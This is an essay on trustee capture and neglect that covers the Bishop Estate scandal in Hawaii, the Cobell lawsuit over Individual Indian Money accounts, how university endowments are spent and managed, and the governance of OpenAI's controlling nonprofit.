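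Three of the five trustees in 1997 had held posts in this chain of appointments. Henry Peters had been speaker of the state's House of Representatives, Richard Wong had been president of its Senate, and Gerard Jervis had sat on the judicial selection commission. Walter Heen, a retired judge who co-wrote the essay, had once applied to join the supreme court, and a commission member asked him what kind of person he would choose as a trustee.

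In 1994 the justices asked a panel of community leaders to suggest candidates. The panel sent five names but left out John Waihee, the governor who had appointed all of the justices. According to the essay, one justice looked at the list and asked, "Where's his name?" The justices ignored the list and chose Jervis, a friend of Waihee's.

Much of this comes from unnamed former justices and officials, and King and colleagues call their evidence about how justices were chosen circumstantial. Not every choice of trustee was political. When the justices deadlocked over three other candidates, they called in Oswald Stender, the trustee King and colleagues admired, and appointed him without an interview. But this process did little to protect the pupils, because it could produce a good trustee only by accident.

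The highest court in the state had a stake in the reputation of the trustees it might have to remove. This form of capture is unusual because it affected the supervisor before any trustee did anything wrong.

### What the trustees took and what the pupils got

The will did not mention pay, and trustees in Hawaii had no legal right to any before 1928. A later state law based their fees on the trust's income. ICNL's *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* quotes a leading expert on trusts who found the formula "practically incomprehensible". The formula did not define "revenue" or "income", or make clear how far losses should count against gains.

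Suppose a formula gives trustees 2% of gains. They make $50 million on one investment and lose $50 million on another, so the schools are no better off. If the formula subtracts losses from gains, the trustees earn nothing. If it counts only gains, they earn $1 million and have a reason to keep taking large risks with the schools' money.

The trustees had been forced to disclose their fees publicly from 1987, and Education Week (1993) reported that each had received $860,653 the year before. At $900,000 each, the five trustees cost $4.5 million a year. This was extraordinary pay for running a charity, but it was less than 0.1% of even the lowest estimate of the estate's value.

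The pupils probably lost far more from the estate's low spending on them. In the year covered by a report published in 1995, it spent $84 million on education and other charity. That was 1.7% of its value if it was worth $5 billion, or 0.8% if it was worth $10 billion. Paying out 4% of the lower value would have meant spending $200 million. The comparison is rough, because much of the land earned little, but the estate also had $44 million of write-offs and reserves for bad investments that year. In 1996 the trustees closed its early education programme, saying they needed to save money.

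Trustees had personal interests in some of the estate's deals. In 1989 they put more than $2 million of their own money into a Texas gas venture in which the estate was also investing. The estate eventually put in $85 million, and its lawyer expected it to recover at most $20 million. Each further payment from the estate could help rescue the trustees' own stakes, whether or not they made it for that reason. Peters also negotiated the purchase of a golf course from the estate on behalf of the club's members, including himself. He said this was proper because he had not acted for the estate in the deal.

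### Why the earlier checks failed

Every year a lawyer called a master, appointed by the probate court, which handles wills and trusts, examined the estate's accounts. In 1992 and again in 1993, one master, James Duffy, recommended a long-term plan for the money and the schools. His successor repeated the advice in 1995, but the trustees still had no plan by the summer of 1997. Duffy told King and colleagues that one person could not examine all the estate's deals, and that the trustees could "simply outlast any master".

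The attorney general could have sued, but the governor appointed him, and no attorney general had ever gone to court to punish or remove a trustee. Pupils and their parents ordinarily had no standing to sue. The estate did not ask for donations, so nobody could protest by refusing to give. Employees knew about some of the problems, but King and colleagues describe them as too intimidated to refuse improper orders.

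In 1997 Na Pua a Pauahi, a group of the schools' supporters, asked the trustees to make a plan, listen to the people it affected and promise not to punish critics. The trustees disputed the group's right to sue. The group's lawyer thought the trustees feared that one successful case would lead to others.

### How the trustees lost their seats

King and four colleagues published their essay in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin* on 9 August 1997. Most of the facts about pay and politics were already public, but these critics were hard to dismiss. They included a senior federal judge, a retired priest, a law professor and a former principal of the Kamehameha girls' school, and four of the five were respected Hawaiian elders. The estate called the essay an attack on the princess's legacy, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006). Three days after the essay appeared, the governor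 ordered an investigation.

| Date | What happened | Trustees who left |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | The attorney general, Margery Bronster, reported "credible allegations" of wrongdoing | None |
| November 1997 | A new master, Colbert Matsumoto, reported heavy losses | None |
| December 1997 | Four of the five justices gave up choosing trustees; Stender and Jervis sued to remove a fellow trustee, Lokelani Lindsey | None |
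| September 1998 | Bronster asked the probate court to remove Wong, Peters and Lindsey | None |
| April 1999 | The federal tax authority demanded that all five trustees go | None |
| May 1999 | One judge removed Lindsey permanently; another removed four trustees temporarily; Stender resigned | All five |

Matsumoto found $264.1 million in losses and reserves against losses in one financial year, more than two and a half times the schools' annual budget (Daysog 1997, *Report rekindles calls for trustee resignations*). The estate replied that it had earned 17% a year from 1980 to 1994. Both claims could be true, since average returns over a long period can be high despite one bad year. In his next report, Matsumoto put losses and reserves for three financial years between 1993 and 1996 at $242.4 million. This is less than his earlier figure for one year, perhaps because some of the losses the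 estate had reserved against never occurred. But over those three years the estate's total return was minus 1.0%, while its annual expenses rose from $42 million to $61 million.

Bronster's petition alleged that Wong and Peters had taken kickbacks from a land deal (Daysog 1998, *Bronster*). A grand jury indicted both men, but the courts later dismissed the charges. All five trustees were still in office seven months after the petition. Bronster, the attorney general who had at last tried to enforce the trust, lost her job before any of them did. The state senate, over which Wong had once presided, ended her tenure in April 1999.

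The same day's newspaper carried the news that broke the deadlock. Daysog (1999), in *IRS wants trustees ousted*, reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, might withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless all five trustees left. The IRS had been auditing the estate since before the essay appeared. In a letter quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii*, it complained that the estate "lacks internal controls". Losing the exemption would have cost $750 million by the interim trustees' estimate, about nine years of educational spending at the mid-1990s rate. Within ten days of the news, no trustee was left in office.

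Stender and Jervis would have removed Lindsey without the IRS, though it took them sixteen months. The whole board was removed because of the tax threat. The IRS did not depend on Hawaii's politicians, and it could impose a cost too large for the probate judge to ignore. A trustee who insisted on staying was now putting $750 million of the schools' money at risk.

The threat was also badly aimed, because the penalty would have fallen on the pupils. A milder federal law let the IRS make individuals return excessive fees they had taken from a charity, but the estate had paid a Washington law firm millions of dollars, mostly to lobby against that law. King and colleagues warned that without it the IRS might have to use its harshest penalty, which is nearly what happened.

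In the final agreement, the estate paid $13.4 million in back taxes and kept its tax exemption. The former trustees settled the attorney general's claims for $20.1 million, of which $15 million went to the schools (Plummer 2000, *Bishop Estate Settlement*). An insurance company paid the settlement, so the trustees kept what they had earned.

### The estate since the reforms

The probate court now appoints the trustees for limited terms from candidates that a screening committee recommends. A chief executive runs the estate, which is called Kamehameha Schools. The state's attorney general also gained a permanent staff to regulate charities, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017).

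The endowment was worth $15.8 billion in June 2025. Kamehameha Schools (2025) reports educational spending of $530 million that year, or 3.8% of the endowment's average value over five years. Adjusted for inflation, the $530 million is about three times what the old trustees spent. Investments earned 7.6% a year over the previous decade, compared with 6.2% for the estate's own benchmark. Good markets explain part of the increase in spending, but the trustees also chose to spend a larger share of the endowment, and they now publish a spending target of 4%.

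The campuses and preschools teach 7,226 children. Hawaii has about 136,000 Native Hawaiians aged 24 or under, so roughly one in nineteen has a place, though scholarships and community programmes reach many more. The admission rules are important because places are valuable.

The schools give preference to children with Hawaiian ancestry. The princess's will mentions such a preference only for aid to orphans and the poor, but it lets the trustees regulate admissions. A white student challenged the policy in the early 2000s. A federal appeals court upheld it by eight votes to seven in December 2006, and the schools settled the next year, before the US Supreme Court decided whether to hear the case (Walsh 2007, *Lawsuit Over Hawaii Schools' Admissions Policy Is Settled*).

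In October 2025 the schools faced a new suit from Students for Fair Admissions, the group that won the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The suit claims that the schools admit children without Hawaiian ancestry only if every Hawaiian applicant has a place, and that this never happens. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Students for Fair Admissions v. Trustees of the Estate*, the suit relies on a federal law that gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. The trustees say the policy is lawful and that they are defending the princess's wishes.

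Two teenagers have joined the suit, and much of the argument so far has been about standing. In early December 2026 the judge questioned whether the schools had denied them an equal chance to compete (Lovell 2026, *Judge Questions Discrimination Claims In Kamehameha Admissions Lawsuit*). He then put off deciding whether to dismiss the case (Ordonio 2026, *Federal judge defers Kamehameha Schools' request to dismiss admissions lawsuit*). A rejected applicant can claim a personal injury more easily than pupils whose trustees lose money on a gas venture.

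### The government's accounts for Native Americans

Native Americans whose land the government holds in trust have a stronger legal position than those pupils, because each has a personal account. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided many reservations into parcels for individuals, often 160 acres for the head of a family. The government kept legal title as trustee, leased land to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pass the income to the owners through what are now called Individual Indian Money accounts. The trust was meant to last 25 years, but Congress extended it indefinitely.

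The owners had not chosen this trustee and could not dismiss it. Officials decided who could lease a parcel and at what price, so an owner might not know what the land was earning.

When an owner died, the heirs usually inherited shares of the whole parcel instead of separate pieces, and their heirs divided the shares again. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year, and most of its owners received less than a dollar. Administering it cost an estimated $17,560 a year, about 16 times its income. With thousands of such tracts to manage, officials were constantly tempted to neglect the books.

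An auditor checking one account would need to know who had owned each share of the land, what every lease had brought in and what the government had paid out. The Department of the Interior, which ran the trust, had no complete record of any of these. It kept old files in scattered offices and warehouses, where damp and rodents had ruined some. It also had no proper system for recording what tenants owed, so it could miss unpaid rent.

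Congress had known of the problem since at least 1915, when a congressional commission warned of "fraud, corruption, and institutional incompetence almost beyond the possibility of comprehension". In the 1990s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen tried to reconcile twenty years of the separate accounts that the government held for tribes, and could not find documents for $2.4 billion of transactions. Without those documents, nobody could show whether any of the money was missing.

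### Cobell's lawsuit

In June 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Montana banker and former treasurer of the Blackfeet tribe, and four others sued the government on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. They first asked for an accounting, a full statement of what the trustee had received and paid out, because without one they could not say how much they had lost.

Judge Royce Lamberth held two cabinet secretaries in contempt in February 1999 because their departments had failed to produce documents. That December, in *Cobell v. Babbitt*, he ruled that the government had broken its duties as trustee. He called its record "fiscal and governmental irresponsibility in its purest form". The government had admitted that it could not give the account holders an accurate accounting.

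Records went on disappearing during the case. The Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents that might have been relevant, and its lawyers waited more than three months before telling the court. In 2001 an investigator for the court hired computer experts, who broke into the Interior Department's system and set up a false account in his name. A thief could have done the same, and missing records would have made the theft hard to trace.

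In 2002 the department estimated that a full accounting would cost $2.4 billion, around six times the total balance of the accounts. An appeals court took Lamberth off the case in 2006, partly because his harsh language about the department made him seem biased. In January 2008 his replacement, James Robertson, concluded that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide.

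That left the two sides to argue over what the government owed without knowing what it had lost.

| Figure | Source | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $27.5 billion | Account holders' settlement proposal, 2005 | Individual account holders' claims |
| $7 billion | Government's offer, 2007 | Individual and tribal claims together |
| About $47 billion | Account holders at trial, 2008 | Money not shown to have reached them, plus the government's gain from using it |
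| $455.6 million | Robertson's award, 2008 | Likely shortfall in the accounts, without interest |

The last two figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, partly because of the burden of proof. Courts usually resolve doubts against a trustee who has kept bad records, since otherwise he could profit by losing them. The account holders therefore counted as still owed any money that the government had collected but could not prove it had paid out. Government accountants checked samples of transactions for which documents survived, found few errors and inferred that the total shortfall was small. Neither method is satisfactory, because a payment may have been made even if the receipt is missing, and the transactions with surviving papers may have been better managed than the rest.

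Interest made the gap much larger. At 5% a year, one dollar withheld in 1900 would have grown to about $200 by 2009. A small disagreement over the early accounts, where the records were worst, could therefore change the total by billions of dollars.

An appeals court overturned Robertson's award in July 2009 and told the government to produce the best accounting it could afford. The case might have gone on for many more years.

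### Capture and neglect

At the Bishop Estate, investigators could identify which trustees had received the fees and which deals had lost money. The accounts were hard to read, but Matsumoto could add up the losses once a court gave him the time and authority. Replacing the trustees then solved much of the problem.

The Interior Department had hundreds of officials on ordinary government salaries, and no small group of them is known to have grown rich from the accounts. Lower pay would have made a seat at the Bishop Estate less attractive to politicians, but ordinary salaries did not make the department keep its books. Changing the people in charge did little for the account holders either, because each new official inherited the same gaps in the files. Some of the money unaccounted for may have been stolen, some may have gone to the wrong owners, and some may never have been missing. Losing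 the records harmed account holders even where nobody had stolen from them, because they could no longer confirm that they had received everything they were due.

The two sides announced a $3.4 billion settlement in December 2009, and Congress approved it a year later. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders' claims and the costs of the case. The other $1.9 billion was mostly to buy small shares of land from willing owners and transfer them to tribes, which would leave fewer accounts to keep.

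Each eligible account holder received $1,000 for the claim that the government had never given them an accounting. The amount was the same whether they had lost nothing or their family had gone without oil royalties for decades. Many also received a second payment for mismanagement of the land and money. It was based partly on the income recorded in their accounts, so an owner could receive less because the government had failed to collect or record their rent. Cobell died in October 2011, fourteen months before the first payments went out.

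## University endowments: who gains from a fund that never ends

In October 2026 Harvard University reported that its endowment had grown by $11.1 billion in a year, to $68 billion. Over the same year it cut its spending on salaries and wages by $104 million. Unlike the Interior Department, Harvard publishes good accounts, so its students and staff know how much money there is, but they have little say in how much of it the university spends on them and how much it saves for people who will arrive long after they leave.

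### Thousands of gifts in one pool

Harvard's endowment consists of about 15,000 separate funds, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Donors have restricted 80% of them to particular uses, such as a professorship or a scholarship. Most of the rest belongs to individual schools, and less than 5% is free to support any programme in the university.

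Universities usually pool such gifts and divide the pool into units, as a mutual fund does. If a donor gives $1 million for scholarships in Greek when a unit costs $100, the scholarship fund gets 10,000 units. When the university pays out $4.50 a unit, the fund has $45,000 to spend on students of Greek. The managers can change the pool's investments, but the income must still go to scholarships in Greek. A court will redirect it under cy-près only if that purpose fails.

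A rich university can therefore run short of usable money. In the year to June 2026 Harvard had a surplus of about $180 million in its restricted funds and a deficit of about $80 million in the unrestricted funds that support its general operations.

Universities choose to do some of this saving themselves. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, cites a survey from the mid-1980s in which 34% of the average university's endowment was "quasi-endowment", money that the university had chosen to save and was free to spend. He also points out that donors can hardly force a university to save less. If they insist that it spend their gift at once, it can put other money into the endowment instead.

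An investment office runs the endowment. Harvard's is a separate company, Harvard Management Company, with its own chief executive. In June 2025 it had 41% of the endowment in private equity (stakes in companies that mostly do not trade on a stock exchange), 31% in hedge funds and 14% in publicly traded shares, according to its *FY25 HMC Annual Report* (2025). Private equity is hard to sell quickly and hard for outsiders to value.

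### How a spending rule works

American research universities generally pay out 4% to 5% of their endowment's value each year, as Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found. A university that spent a fixed share of the current value would have to make deep cuts whenever the market crashed, so most use a formula that spreads the change over several years. Many apply their rate to the average value over three years. Yale in the 1980s used this one:

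spending = 70% of last year's spending + 30% of (4.5% × current value)

Suppose a $1 billion fund that spends $45 million a year loses 30% of its value and then stays at $700 million. The table shows what it would spend under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| | Value of fund | 4.5% of current value | 4.5% of three-year average | Yale's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
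| Year 1 | 700 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| Year 2 | 700 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 38.1 |
| Year 3 | 700 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| Year 4 | 700 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.7 |

Yale's formula turns a sudden cut of 30% into a first cut of 9%, which gives the university time to shrink by not replacing people who retire. Over the four years it also spends about $24 million more than it would without smoothing. This leaves less for later students, because the fund has less invested when the market recovers.

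The same kind of formula holds spending down in a boom. Harvard paid out $2.6 billion in the year to June 2026, which was 4.6% of the endowment's value at the start of the year but only 3.8% of its value at the end.

### Should today's students save for tomorrow's?

The economist James Tobin gave the usual justification for these rules in 1974, when he described trustees as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume that the university is immortal and give the same weight to a student in a hundred years as to one today, so they should spend only what the endowment can sustain forever, which is roughly its return after inflation. They should also ignore future gifts and expand the university's activities only once the money has arrived.

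Hansmann, a Yale law professor, doubts that it is fair for a university to save for future students. Economies usually grow, so future students will probably be richer than current ones. A university that saves is therefore taking from poorer students to help richer ones. Fairness might even require it to borrow and let future students repay the debt through higher fees.

Saving could still do more good than harm if investments grow faster than incomes. Hansmann puts the long-run return on endowments at about 4% a year after inflation and the growth of income per person at about 2%. At those rates, a dollar withheld from a student today becomes about $7 in fifty years and goes to a student 2.7 times as rich. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the later student gains more than two and a half times what the earlier one loses. If it is worth only a quarter as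 much, the gain and the loss are about equal. Tobin's rule therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer, and trustees seldom discuss that assumption.

Some universities say they must save because education keeps getting more expensive. Hansmann thinks rising costs are a reason to spend sooner, since it makes little sense to buy less education while it is cheap in order to buy more when it is expensive. He also sees no reason for trustees to plan around future tuition fees but ignore future gifts. Research, teaching and libraries are already investments in the future, so a university that adds a dollar to its endowment is implicitly betting that shares will yield more than educating another student would.

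A better reason to save is to have a reserve for bad times. A university cannot sell shares in itself, its buildings make poor security for a loan, and it cannot easily dismiss tenured professors. Hansmann calculated that Yale's endowment in 1986 could have replaced all of the university's federal funding for twenty years.

Yale did not use its endowment this way in the 1970s, when demand fell, energy costs rose and government support stopped growing. Between 1971 and 1980 it withdrew an average of 2.2% of the endowment a year, net of new gifts, less than in the boom years of the late 1960s. But the endowment had lost almost half its real value by 1982, so the trustees may not have wanted to sell shares when prices were low.

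Hansmann suspects that part of the explanation lies with the trustees, who often come from business. They can follow the endowment more easily than the quality of the research, and they expect blame if the university runs out of money but little credit if its scholars do well. They may come to treat a growing endowment as a goal in itself. He offers this as a possibility, with little data beyond Yale's accounts.

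### What universities do after a loss

Brown and colleagues tested this idea on about 200 American universities that award doctorates, using records from 1987 to 2009, a period that included the crashes of the early 2000s and 2008. They compared each university only with others of its type, public or private, in the same state and year. Two private universities in Illinois, for example, faced the same local economy, so the researchers could see whether the one that had a worse year in the markets also cut its payout more.

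Universities mostly cut their payouts after a loss. A 10% loss reduced the payout by about 8% in the same year, or by about 11% in the stricter comparison within states. Gains of the same size had a much smaller effect. If trustees had followed their own formulas, a loss would have had almost no effect on that year's payout. If they had treated the endowment as a reserve, they would have paid out more after a loss.

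For 69 universities, the researchers knew the exact payout formula, so they could calculate what each should have paid. After a loss equal to 10% of the university's annual budget, the payout fell about half a percentage point below what the formula required. On a $1 billion endowment, that is $5 million a year the university had planned to spend but withheld.

The law may have forced some of these cuts, because for much of the period most states barred universities from spending a gift that had fallen below its original value. The researchers allowed for this restriction and found almost the same result.

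In more than two-thirds of universities, the president sits on the endowment's investment committee. The cuts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its size when the current president took office. Presidents seem not to have wanted to leave a smaller fund than they inherited. The estimate rests on only the eighth of observations that fell within that range, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the pattern.

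Much of the loss fell on staff. An endowment loss equal to 10% of a university's budget led to 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors in the same year, and another 6.1% fewer in the next. Universities cut secretaries and maintenance workers to a similar extent, but the researchers found no effect on the number of administrators. They measured these cuts against similar universities, so some of the "cuts" were only slower growth.

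The effect on professors is surprisingly large. At a 5% payout, an endowment loss equal to 10% of a year's budget reduces annual income by only 0.5% of the budget. A university would not need to lose 9% of its professors to save that much. Either universities overreacted badly, or those with the worst losses had other problems that the comparison did not account for.

The way endowments were invested may have made the cuts worse. Universities with more money in hedge funds and private equity tended to make larger cuts to faculty and secretaries in a downturn, according to NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary of the same research.

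### Do the investment managers earn their fees?

Hard-to-sell investments might be worth holding if they earned more. In a 2018 paper, the finance professors Sandeep Dahiya and David Yermack examined tax filings from more than 28,000 American nonprofits for 2009 to 2016. The median endowment returned around five percentage points a year less than a mix of 60% American shares and 40% government bonds. Much of that gap arose because endowments took less risk during a long rise in share prices, but about one point a year remained after the professors adjusted for risk. Universities did worse than other nonprofits, and large funds did no better than small ones.

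In a 2020 article, Richard Ennis, a former investment consultant, compared the average educational endowment's returns with those of the mix of cheap index funds that would have tracked it most closely. The endowments had trailed the index funds by about 1.6 percentage points a year over roughly a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, and he blamed mainly the cost of managing them.

A gap of 1.6 percentage points would cost a $10 billion endowment $160 million a year, over a third of its annual payout at a 4.5% spending rate. The university could lose this money with honest accounts and no broken rules, and the outside managers would collect their fees whether or not they beat an index fund. Lower returns also weaken the case for saving. At 3% a year instead of 4%, a dollar withheld from today's students grows to $4.40 after fifty years instead of $7.

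Both studies cover a period when American shares did unusually well, which raised the returns of any benchmark made up largely of them. The finance researchers Brad Barber and Guojun Wang found that over a longer period, from 1991 to 2011, the average endowment roughly matched a mix of share and bond indexes. A small group of elite universities beat that mix because of their alternative investments.

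Some of the largest funds have also done very well recently. The figures below, for years ending in June 2026, come from *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) and Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*.

| University | Size of fund | Return in the latest year | Average yearly return over ten years |
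|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $68 billion | 27.1% | 11.4% (nine years) |
| Stanford | $61.5 billion | 31.7% | 12.5% |
| Pennsylvania | $31.1 billion | 27.4% | 12.0% |
| MIT | $29.2 billion | 10.3% | 11.7% |

The median American university endowment returned 16.2% that year, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (2026).

The research firm MPI estimates that extra exposure to the rocket maker SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026, produced roughly half of Stanford's and Pennsylvania's returns. Harvard's stake was worth $2.2 billion. MIT finished far behind that year but was less than a percentage point behind Stanford over ten years. Investing early in SpaceX may have taken skill, or access that a small college lacks, but one success is weak evidence that managers can repeat it. The ten-year returns would need Ennis's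 adjustment for risk before anyone could call them proof of good management.

### Independence and continuity

Universities can defend large endowments as protection from political interference, even if the funds don't beat the market. In the eighteenth century, the Massachusetts legislature supplied 55% of Harvard's income and expected a say in its religious teaching. Connecticut treated Yale similarly. Both states stopped paying in the early nineteenth century, largely because the public had turned against the universities' religious views. Harvard and Yale then built endowments that supplied more than 40% of their income by the 1840s, and politicians largely left them alone for the rest of the century.

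Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) quotes the law professor Lawrence Solum, who thinks society gains from institutions that produce knowledge without having to please customers or voters. Much of that knowledge consists of ideas that nobody can patent or sell. An endowment also makes a university's promises more believable. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) observes that a large fund lets a university commit to good staff and programmes, and that donors prefer to give to something lasting.

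Hansmann accepts that independence is one of the better reasons for an endowment, but he notes that Boston's business elite, who had given much of Harvard's endowment, came to dominate its administration. Independence protects bad work as well as good. Adam Smith complained in the eighteenth century that endowed colleges gave their teachers little reason to teach well.

A reserve is valuable only if someone is eventually willing to spend it. Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) describe the endowment as resting on an implicit promise to invest in the university itself one day, when good projects appear, but they write that after decades of growth that day "never seems to come".

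### Robertson v. Princeton

A donor who wants to control how a university uses her gift can try to keep a role in managing it. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton University $35 million in shares of A&P, the grocery chain that had made Marie's family rich. They put the gift in a separate foundation to support a graduate programme at Princeton's school of public and international affairs. The programme was to prepare students for government careers, especially federal jobs in foreign affairs. The university chose four of the foundation's seven trustees and the Robertson family chose three.

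Members of the Robertson family sued Princeton in 2002. They alleged that the university had spent more than $200 million outside the gift's purpose, and that few of the programme's graduates had taken the federal jobs the Robertsons had in mind. They wanted to take the money away from Princeton and use it elsewhere.

Princeton replied that the family was reading the purpose too narrowly. It argued that professors and research serving the whole school also served the graduate programme. It added that many graduates worked in other kinds of public service, and a university could not make its graduates join the State Department.

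This kind of drift is hard to prove, partly because the Robertsons' deed supported two readings of the gift's purpose. Princeton had a strong case if the purpose was to run a good school for future officials. If it was to supply the government with diplomats, the judgment would depend on how many the school had supplied, and how many it could have supplied when banks and consulting firms were paying more.

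Princeton and the family settled in December 2008, shortly before trial, so no court decided whether the use of the money had departed from the gift's purpose. Princeton kept the fund, which had been worth about $900 million that summer, and gained full control of it. In return it agreed to provide $40 million for the family's legal costs and $50 million for a new foundation to prepare students for government service. Princeton spent about as much on its own lawyers as the family did. At a 4.5% payout, the combined $80 million or so would have funded $3.6 million of scholarships a year forever.

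The family's three seats helped them get into court, which the parents of Ray County, Missouri, could not do. But with only three of seven votes, the family could not change how Princeton spent the money, and they needed a large fortune of their own to pursue the case for six years.

### The endowment tax

Politicians may be tempted to tax or seize a large fund that grows while its owner raises fees. Hansmann notes that rulers seized the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in ninth-century China and of monasteries in sixteenth-century England, partly because it seemed excessive for the services the monks provided. By 1987 Congress was considering a 5% tax on the investment income of all tax-exempt organisations, including universities.

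In 2017, Congress passed a 1.4% tax on the net investment income of private universities with at least 500 students and endowments of more than $500,000 per student. In May 2025, universities faced proposals to raise the rate to as high as 21% (Tait 2025, *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*). The law President Trump signed that July set rates below 21%, which apply to tax years beginning in 2026 or later.

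| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
| More than $2 million | 8% |

The new law covers only institutions with at least 3,000 tuition-paying students. Bowdoin College in Maine, whose endowment reached $3.6 billion in 2026, is exempt because it has fewer. The tax rate applies to all of a university's investment income, so its tax bill doubles when its endowment rises just above $2 million per student.

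The tax is much milder than what happened to the monasteries, but it does little to discourage hoarding. A university owes the same tax on a dollar of investment income whether it spends the dollar on scholarships or saves it. American law already requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, and a similar rule for universities would more directly address the behaviour that Brown and colleagues found. But it would also weaken the reserve that makes a university independent.

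### Harvard's reserve in use

A dispute over federal funding has seriously tested Harvard's reserve. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze much of the university's research money. The government later sought $500 million to settle its investigations and threatened Harvard's access to federal student aid, according to Higher Ed Dive. Harvard sued and won the first rulings, which the government has appealed. The university spent $157 million defending itself in the year to June 2026.

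Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20% that year, to $506 million, and the university covered about $400 million of research spending itself (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). Few institutions without a large endowment could have afforded to resist for so long, and Harvard's case is probably the best modern evidence for the argument from independence.

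Harvard nevertheless made deep cuts. It froze hiring and the pay of non-union staff, and in the summer of 2026 its largest faculty eliminated 165 positions to save roughly $20 million a year. Restrictions on the endowment partly explain these cuts. If less than 5% of the endowment is free for any use, the flexible part is worth at most $3.4 billion, and its income already pays for existing programmes. Even so, a fund of that size could have covered the $120 million fall in federal research revenue for many years. Harvard chose to protect the fund and increased its cash reserve by a quarter, to $3 billion, in case the dispute gets worse.

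Other universities are in a similar position. At Johns Hopkins, which depends heavily on research grants, the endowment grew by nearly 40% in the same year, to $19 billion, while federal grants lagged (Wolfe, 2026, *Johns Hopkins endowment grows nearly 40% to $19 billion*).

Harvard expects the higher tax to cost it about $300 million a year, more than a tenth of its payout. To help pay the first bill, it has kept the payout for the year to June 2027 at the previous year's level. Under Yale's old formula, which Harvard does not use, the payout would have risen by about $140 million. By that measure, Harvard's present students and staff are giving up that amount just after the endowment gained $11.1 billion.

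## OpenAI's charity: a fund held for humanity

The charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held about $167 billion in company shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, ten years after the charity's founding, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. By comparison, Harvard took almost four centuries to build an endowment of $68 billion.

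Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The charity's directors are in much the same position as trustees. It differs from the usual perpetual endowment because no founder set aside the shares it holds to produce an income forever.

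Unlike the farm's poor, who lived in one town, OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone, including people not yet born. They can neither supervise the directors nor sue them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

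### A company with a ceiling on profits

Training AI systems soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could raise money from investors. It capped what investors could earn, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. Microsoft, its largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI. If OpenAI succeeded far beyond expectations, the charity was supposed to receive most of the gains and decide how to use them.

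In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It had the legal power to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors considered suing. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat.

If the trustees of the invented farm dismissed its manager, they would still have a thousand acres. Much of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who could quit, and in computers that Microsoft supplied. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, so a better-prepared board might have won. Even so, the episode showed that a board gains little from the right to dismiss a manager if the most valuable assets would leave with him.

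### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would become an ordinary minority shareholder and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

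Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". It had already conceded the main point on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted this change.

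The final version of the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. The table draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

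| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
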